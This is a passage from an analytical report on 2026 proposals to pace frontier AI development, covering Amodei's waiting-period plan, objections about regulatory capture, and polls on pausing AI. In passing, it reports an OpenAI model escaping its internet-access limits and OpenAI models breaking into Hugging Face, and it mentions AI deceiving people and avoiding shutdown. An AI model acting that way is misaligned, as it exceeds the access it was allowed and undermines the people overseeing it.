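|---|---|---|---|
| **60–90-day wait** | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
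| **60–90-day wait** | AI able to automate nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| **60-day wait** | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| **14-day wait** | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| **14-day wait** | AI able to automate nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| **14-day wait** | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
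| **One six-week delay to pre-training** | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |

The wait applies to each new model, so the delays add up. They do so slowly because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The single delay to pre-training has even less effect because the rest of Anthropic's research continues, although Lifland thinks his estimate of that effect is slightly too low. Both analyses use the same model of AI progress, from Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, so neither independently confirms the other.

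If the estimates are roughly right, the plan would not produce the delay of a year or two that Amodei hopes for. A 60-day wait produces 2.1 days of delay for each day of waiting. At that rate, a one-year delay would require a wait of about 174 days after every model. The wait would probably need to be even longer, because each day of waiting seems to produce less delay as the wait grows (the figure for a 14-day wait is 2.6 days). An agency with the power to lengthen the wait could require this, but it would have to go well beyond the 90 days that Amodei suggests.

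People who want a full stop were scathing. In September the mathematician Olle Häggström compared the AI companies to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's plan to slowing down to 50. He later decided, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), that 85 would have been more accurate. If superintelligence is six generations of models away, as he supposes it might be, six 14-day waits would delay it by only 84 days, even if all research stopped during each one.

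Lifland welcomed the waiting period and most of the proposed law but thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so he considers an international agreement almost essential. He would rather limit the compute that companies use for AI research than have officials judge whether each model is safe, because nobody yet knows how to do that reliably. Both plans would allow frontier training to continue, so they fall well short of the prohibition in the Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence.

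Amodei rejects a stop for three reasons: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, people would lose its benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if he lost that belief. He also considers a pause infeasible, partly because the tools called for in the July statement, which he signed, are missing. If governments developed them, a pause would become more feasible, though he would still consider it undesirable. Carlsmith's proposal to build the brakes first would leave the decision about whether to pause for later.

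### Objections from the other side

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In the summer of 2026, Amodei proposed regulating AI like cars, aircraft and medicines, with mandatory technical tests for frontier models. Sacks then said in August that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that issue driving licences and are known for long queues.

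The economic argument behind the charge of capture is that fixed costs weigh more heavily on smaller companies. If tests, audits and lawyers cost every developer $20 million a year, Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $65 billion a year in July, would spend about 0.03% of its revenue on them, while a rival with revenue of $100 million would spend 20%. The rule would hurt both but leave Anthropic with less competition, which might be worth much more than $20 million.

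Kahn replies that many industries thrive under safety regulation. Aviation and medicine do, but this is a better response to the worry that rules would ruin the AI industry than to the worry that they would leave it to a few large companies. Boeing and Airbus build most of the world's large airliners, though the enormous cost of developing an aircraft would probably limit competition even without regulators.

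The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) opposed a pause for a different reason. It takes the possible loss of control over frontier AI seriously, but sees the Hugging Face attack as a reason to build better testing environments rather than stop development. It argues that attackers can make up for weaker models with more human work, so withholding the best models could leave defenders worse off.

This is a reasonable objection to a ban on releasing models, but it hardly applies to the waiting period. Amodei's rule would stop a company from using a new model to improve later ones, but a hospital or bank could presumably still use it to find flaws in its software. The advice about testing also does little to address the worry that models will soon be too capable for any test environment to contain.

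*How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reports critics' argument that a slowdown among the largest companies could consolidate their power just as many others were trying to catch up. The effect would depend on who slowed down. If only the leaders did, the others would gain on them, and the best open-weight models were already only four to ten months behind. The critics' prediction is more plausible if smaller companies also had to slow down, or had to pass expensive tests once they reached the same level.

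Chinese readers had their own reasons for suspicion. An analysis from Fudan University examined the "safety narrative" behind Anthropic's earlier call for a global pause, along with the company's commercial motives. Amodei's September essay probably did little to reassure them. He wrote that pacing need not end the United States' lead in AI, and he proposed talks with China while keeping controls on chip exports. To Beijing, this could look like the Baruch Plan, with one side keeping its advantage during negotiations. The US and Chinese governments agreed in September to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a much smaller commitment for both sides.

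### Who should set the pace

Dave Karpf, a scholar who has long studied the manifestos of technology executives, believes that Amodei means what he writes. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf argues that Amodei's sincerity matters less than people think. In his view, every part of the September plan benefited Anthropic, Anthropic could revise any part that got in its way, and Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public.

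Karpf's most detailed objection is to the embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the government requires banks to accept those supervisors and can impose heavy fines. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise junior jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators who earned a fifth as much would eventually apply for those jobs, and any who earned the same would probably depend on funders who had invested heavily in Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which approved Enron's accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

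The objection about pay is good, and making evaluators compulsory would not fully answer it. Banking offers a partial solution. Some American bank supervisors are paid from compulsory fees on the banks, so the money still comes from the industry, but no bank can withdraw it because it dislikes a report.

Karpf is less fair to Amodei in describing the plan as self-regulation. In September, Amodei had already called on governments to require evaluators at every frontier company, and in November he proposed letting the government block models. Karpf's criticism fits OpenAI's November plan much better.

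### Testing the charge of capture

An executive can be both sincerely concerned and self-interested, although in Andreessen's version of the Prohibition story the Baptists and the bootleggers are different people. Behaviour is therefore useful evidence when one motive would predict it and the other would not. We learn little about a company's motives when it asks the government to require what it already does, because a sincere company would set an example first and a cynical one would ask for rules it could easily meet.

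| Question | What self-interest predicts | What sincere concern predicts | The record |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who bears the costs?** | Mainly rivals and newcomers | The leading companies first | New duties would fall on frontier companies, but Amodei also supports export controls that burden Chinese rivals |
| **Do the companies delay their own models?** | Only after a scandal, or when delay is cheap | Yes, even without a scandal and at some cost | Anthropic delayed one by at least six weeks without an incident; OpenAI paused twice after incidents |
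| **Are small developers exempt?** | No, or only for a while | Yes, unless their models are dangerous | Mostly yes in a California law that Anthropic supported; unclear in the November plans |
| **Do they accept outside control?** | Only from bodies they can influence | Yes, including bodies that can stop them | Anthropic proposes a government veto; OpenAI names no enforcer |

Amodei's positions on state law and liability are some of the best evidence against the charge of regulatory capture, because both would expose Anthropic to costs that its lobbyists could try to avoid. A large company that wants to capture its regulator usually wants one national law that overrides stricter state laws, and protection from lawsuits if it complies. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free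 to go further. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause, even if they have complied with AI legislation.

This evidence is not conclusive, since liability can also help large companies if nervous customers avoid small suppliers, as websites did when Europe's privacy law took effect. Amodei's support for three bills to tighten controls on AI chips is harder to interpret. The controls would hold back the Chinese developers who compete with Anthropic on price, but someone who sincerely feared that an authoritarian state would build powerful AI first would also support them.

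*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic's delay was not a response to a security incident, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledged the competitive disadvantage of slowing down. OpenAI paused in September after one of its models escaped the limits on its internet access. The pause may well have been the right decision, but a company that cared only about its reputation would probably have paused too.

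The cost of Anthropic's delay is uncertain. Between the start of 2025 and July 2026, the company's annualized revenue doubled roughly every three months. If that growth continued and the delay pushed all of it back by six weeks, revenue at any later date would be about a quarter lower than otherwise. The actual loss is probably far smaller, because Anthropic can keep selling and improving its existing models. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters, noted that the shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, which is weak evidence that investors did not expect a large loss.

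Anthropic chose a wait of 14 days for itself but asks the law to require at least four times as long. It has a sincere reason, since a company that waited 90 days while its rivals waited none might lose the lead that gives it influence. But Anthropic would therefore take on the longer, more burdensome wait only when its rivals had to as well.

When Sacks accused Anthropic of harming start-ups in 2025, Amodei replied that start-ups were among its most important customers and that SB 53, the California law Anthropic supported, exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million. SB 53 applies only to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. At the prices used earlier for Grok 4, a training run of that size would cost about $140 million, which few small companies could afford. If only companies above the revenue limit had to pay the $20 million in fixed costs, each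 would spend at most 4% of its annual revenue on them.

The November plans are less clear. Amodei refers to "frontier AI companies", which suggests a similar exemption, and OpenAI's thresholds would depend on what a model can do. Such thresholds would eventually cover small developers, because training a model of any given ability keeps getting cheaper. They would be hardest on developers who publish their models, because those developers could not promise to withdraw a dangerous model or monitor its users. They might therefore fail a safety test that a company selling access could pass. A sincere regulator might still want that rule, but it would leave fewer people in control of the most capable systems.

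Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei proposes that the government be able to stop even a training run inside the company, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary decisions. Few companies trying to capture a regulator would ask for one with that power. But Anthropic has so far accepted this control only in principle. It can still end its voluntary commitments, and an outline is easier to support than a bill that specifies who will enforce it and how.

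OpenAI's record is weaker. It promised to match Anthropic on evaluators and joined the White House accord, but its November plan relies on companies agreeing on standards among themselves. Brockman, who co-wrote the plan, also helped launch the political fund that opposes strict AI regulation. The fund dates from a year before the summer's attacks, so he may have changed his mind. Withdrawing his support would be much better evidence of that than an essay.

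Opponents of centralization have most reason to fear the waiver from competition law in Amodei's plan. Anthropic spends so much on computing power largely because its rivals do too. If the leading companies agreed to slow down together, each could spend less without losing customers to the others. That would be a sensible way to end a dangerous race, but a cartel would benefit from the same agreement. The danger would be smaller if the waiver covered only safety standards and the pace of training, not prices or customers, and required a public authority to approve each agreement. Smaller companies could also ask to see the terms.

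## Opinion polls and surveys

Well before Amodei and Altman called for a slowdown in September 2026, most Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Far fewer want it to stop, and the number depends considerably on which other answers a poll offers.

### How fast AI is moving

At the end of September 2026, AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, asked US adults about the pace of AI development. 64% called it too fast and 8% too slow (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*), while 27% called it "about right" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

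Earlier polls gave similar results. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports on a February survey. Fox News asked voters about the use of AI rather than its development. The 2023 figures in *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* imply that about half of Americans already thought AI was moving too fast.

| Poll | Sample and date | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
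|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | 2,140 adults, 24–28 September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% | – |
| Pew Research Center | Adults, 17–23 February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| Fox News | Registered voters, early 2026 | About 60% | About 30% | 6% | – |
| AIMS | Adults, 2023 | About 49% | 30% | 2.5% | 19% |

Pew offered "not sure" as an answer, and 16% of respondents chose it. Yet Pew's figure for "too fast" is almost the same as AP-NORC's. People without a firm opinion may therefore choose "about right" when "not sure" isn't an option, which would make the "too fast" figure fairly reliable. Eileen Yam, who works on these surveys at Pew, told 80,000 Hours that around a fifth of people say they are not sure on some AI questions.

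Democrats and Republicans may be diverging on the pace of AI development. Around the start of June, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. In the later AP-NORC poll, the figures were 76% and 54%. The pollsters used different methods, so the comparison is weak evidence of a change. But President Trump has opposed a slowdown, and some Republicans may have adopted his view.

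General attitudes to AI are also negative. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five US surveys, all based on random samples, and finds more negative than positive views in every one. The size of the gap and the share of positive answers both depend on whether people can choose a middle answer. When Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited, 37% did, and 9% were more excited than concerned. When Quinnipiac University asked in March whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's daily lives, 34% expected more good.

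These attitudes changed little in 2026. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) shows that the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared, and was still 52% in June 2026. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good was 55% in March and 53% in September, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face and the heads of the leading companies had called for a slowdown.

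### Support for a pause or a ban

The Future of Life Institute published a poll alongside its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The institute was campaigning for a ban, so the design of its questions matters. The institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) shows that respondents read a description of superhuman AI before they gave their views. They read that proponents expected enormous benefits and critics extreme risks, and that many AI researchers thought such systems could follow within months or even weeks of AI that matched human experts.

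After reading this, 64% of respondents opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* breaks this down into 30% who wanted nobody ever to build it and 34% who would allow it once developers had shown it was safe and controllable.

Later polls also included milder options. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered four options for what American AI companies should do. A Fox News poll, reported in *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025), offered two. Common Dreams reported a poll on the Sanders and Casar proposal by the progressive firm Data for Progress.

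| Poll | Sample and date | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 US adults, 29 September–5 October 2025 | An immediate pause until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds in favour |
| Fox News | Registered voters, December 2025 | Careful development, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | 8 in 10 careful, 2 in 10 rapid |
| Data for Progress | Over 1,300 likely voters, September 2026 | A pause until guardrails exist, plus a ban on superintelligence | More than two-thirds in favour |
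| Quinnipiac University Poll | US adults, September 2026 | Four options for the pace of development | 30% stop until companies' systems can be evaluated for safety, 47% slow down |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | The same | Independent safety standards, even if they slow AI down | 86% in favour, 9% against |

About twice as many people support a pause when asked only to approve or reject it as when they can choose a slowdown instead. Some of the difference may come from the dates and the exact conditions, but CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found in September 2026 that Americans wanted to slow AI down without stopping it. Many people would apparently accept a pause but prefer something less drastic, which is closer to Amodei's pacing than to PauseAI's treaty, though "slow down" could mean a delay of two months or twenty years.

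People can also approve of several incompatible policies if a pollster asks about each one separately. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 52% of people who worked in AI supported unrestricted development, yet heavy regulation was that group's most popular option, so some of them must have supported both. The Fox News question has the opposite problem, because people had to choose between caution and competing with China when many would want both.

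The institute also reports that people who know more about AI are more cautious. Among those who did best on its test of what AI could already do, 72% opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49% of those who did worst. But the correct answers included that AI can deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. People who already believed AI was dangerous would tend to score well, so the test measured worry as well as knowledge.

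Regulating AI is more popular than halting its development. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that US voters preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative it offered. The institute advocates AI regulation, but Quinnipiac's 86% figure is consistent with this finding.

### Opinion in other countries

A worldwide halt would need support outside the United States, and many people in other countries feel better about AI than Americans do. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America were more nervous. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* reports that 35% of Americans considered AI's current effect on society negative and 10% positive, while most thought it mixed.

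Ipsos measures nervousness by asking people whether they agree that "products and services using artificial intelligence make me nervous". According to RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?*, 63% of American adults agreed in one Ipsos poll. A person could agree because of a bad experience with a customer-service chatbot, so agreement is weak evidence of support for a treaty.

Gallup's results are more favourable still. Chalfant (2026) reports in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* that positive feelings outnumbered negative ones in 34 of 37 countries. Gault (2026) reports in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more afraid of the future, a pattern Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West".

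People can feel positive about AI and still want strict limits on it. But campaigners cannot assume that majorities found in the United States exist in every country. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of earlier research, also warns against generalizing between countries.

### Who people fear and whom they trust

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% of respondents worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents. The question comes close to a choice between the two views in this dispute, but "people" could mean a lone criminal with an open-weight model as well as a government or a monopoly, so someone could choose that answer and still want much tighter central control of AI.

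Most Americans also worry about AI itself. When Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?", 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Because of the words "could potentially", a person who puts the chance at 1% might reasonably be somewhat concerned. The 38% is probably a better guide than the combined 73% to how many people take the danger very seriously.

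The Future of Life Institute asked about concentrated power more directly. It listed possible risks of superhuman AI and asked whether each was a good reason not to build it:

| Risk | All adults | High scorers on the AI test | Low scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential extinction of humanity | 66% | 79% | 48% |
| AI becoming impossible to control | 66% | 77% | 52% |
| Power concentrated in whoever creates it | 65% | 75% | 48% |
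| AI replacing human decision-making | 65% | 75% | 49% |

The difference between the results for extinction and concentrated power is well within the 2.2-point margin of error. The public seems to share both fears, as PauseAI and Sanders do. But the answers barely vary across risks, so it is also possible that people who dislike AI agree with almost any reason not to build it.

Polls suggest that many Americans want AI controlled but distrust the institutions that could control it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* found in the summer of 2026 that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. But 63% of voters in the early-2026 Fox News poll lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate it properly. According to Quinnipiac, 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In AP-NORC's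 poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither.

Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), a collection of poll results compiled by a group that campaigns for regulation, reports that voters trust states over the federal government to regulate AI by more than three to one. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, people most often chose international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations to decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. Technology companies came fourth. That result is encouraging for supporters of a treaty, but people might feel less goodwill towards an international agency with inspectors and the power to shut down data centres than they do towards scientists.

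### Buterin's polls of his readers

In 2023 Vitalik Buterin ran nine polls asking his Twitter followers whether they would prefer a monopoly, in which one group developed highly advanced AI with a ten-year head start, or a ten-year delay for everyone. The groups included corporations, governments and multinational bodies. Delay won all nine polls, seven of them by at least two to one.

Buterin's followers preferred a long halt to every monopolist he proposed, including an international body like those in some treaty designs. This matters because opponents of a halt often argue that it would concentrate power. For people who fear centralization, a halt may be the lesser evil if the alternative is a monopoly.

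The polls let respondents choose a ten-year delay without choosing anyone to enforce it, although real enforcement might need the kind of central authority they disliked. The polls also had no option for many competing developers, which some respondents would probably have preferred to either choice.

The polls do not show what the general public thinks. Nielsen points out that Buterin's followers tend to be interested in alternatives to state-run currencies, so one would expect them to reject centralized solutions. Suppose that 70% of cryptocurrency enthusiasts prefer delay and 40% of other people do. If enthusiasts cast 90% of the votes, delay wins with 67%. If they make up 10% of the public, a vote of everyone would give delay only 43%. Repeating the poll nine times with much the same voters, or adding a million more like them, would not correct this bias.

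Self-selection can distort even professional polls. Roser cites a survey that anyone could sign up for, in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked its randomly recruited panel the same question, 3% agreed.

Buterin's polls are more useful as evidence about people who already distrust central authority. They suggest these people could join a coalition for slowing AI if its plan did not leave one organisation in charge of the technology.

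### What AI researchers think

AI researchers are more divided than the public over how fast AI should develop. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a late 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. When asked what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, about 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress.

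The same survey shows that wording affects experts' answers too. When Grace and colleagues asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, the median answer was 5%. When they asked another randomly chosen group about the same outcome resulting specifically from people's inability to control AI, the median was 10%. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause the outcome, so the second answer should have been no higher, but naming a cause apparently made the danger easier to imagine.

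About 15% of the researchers contacted took part, and they answered before the break-ins of 2026. Being paid to work in the field may also have made them more hopeful about it. When Pew surveyed about 1,000 American AI experts in 2024, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of the public.

### Experiments with the message

In experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi randomly assigned 10,800 people to see headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits, and then measured their concerns. Random assignment let them measure the effect of the headlines, which can't be done by comparing polls from different months because the news changes too.

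Headlines about AI catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which remained their larger concern. This is evidence against the AI Now Institute's complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, at least among ordinary readers. Such talk could still displace other issues in a legislature, because politicians have limited time and can pass only so many laws.

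Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that campaigners can talk about extinction without losing people who care about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi did not compare messages about extinction with messages about concentrated power, or measure whether anyone would protest, so their results do not show which message would bring the most people to a march.

Adding detail to a question does not always change the balance of opinion. In a 2023 AI Policy Institute poll, 72% of Americans preferred slowing AI down and 8% preferred speeding it up. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that in a more detailed version of the question, 72% again chose slowing down, while 15% chose speeding up. The extra detail seems mainly to have led undecided people to favor speeding up.

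### Why so few people march

The United States has roughly 270 million adults. If 30% want companies to stop building powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, that is about 80 million people. If only one in 10,000 of them marched, they would form a crowd of 8,000, far larger than any of the AI protests described earlier.

Answering a pollster takes even less commitment than signing up to PauseAI. Most people also do not think much about AI, as Yam points out. Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 6,594 people online in March and found that 79% were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from job losses caused by AI. Yet it concluded that voters did not see those losses as an immediate threat, which would give them little reason to march now.

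Many may also consider protest pointless. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 67% expected somebody to develop superhuman AI, while 23% thought technical limits or governments would prevent it. This resembles the fatalism inside the industry, and it could become self-fulfilling if people who oppose the technology don't protest because they think they have already lost.

Slowing AI development is the most popular position, at 47%, but it is hard to organize around. Its supporters may find a march for a full stop too extreme, and Amodei and Altman are already calling for a slowdown. Neither major party has won the public's trust on AI, so people who want stricter rules have no obvious candidate to support. A politician who promised independent safety standards might therefore win votes from far more people than have joined PauseAI's marches.
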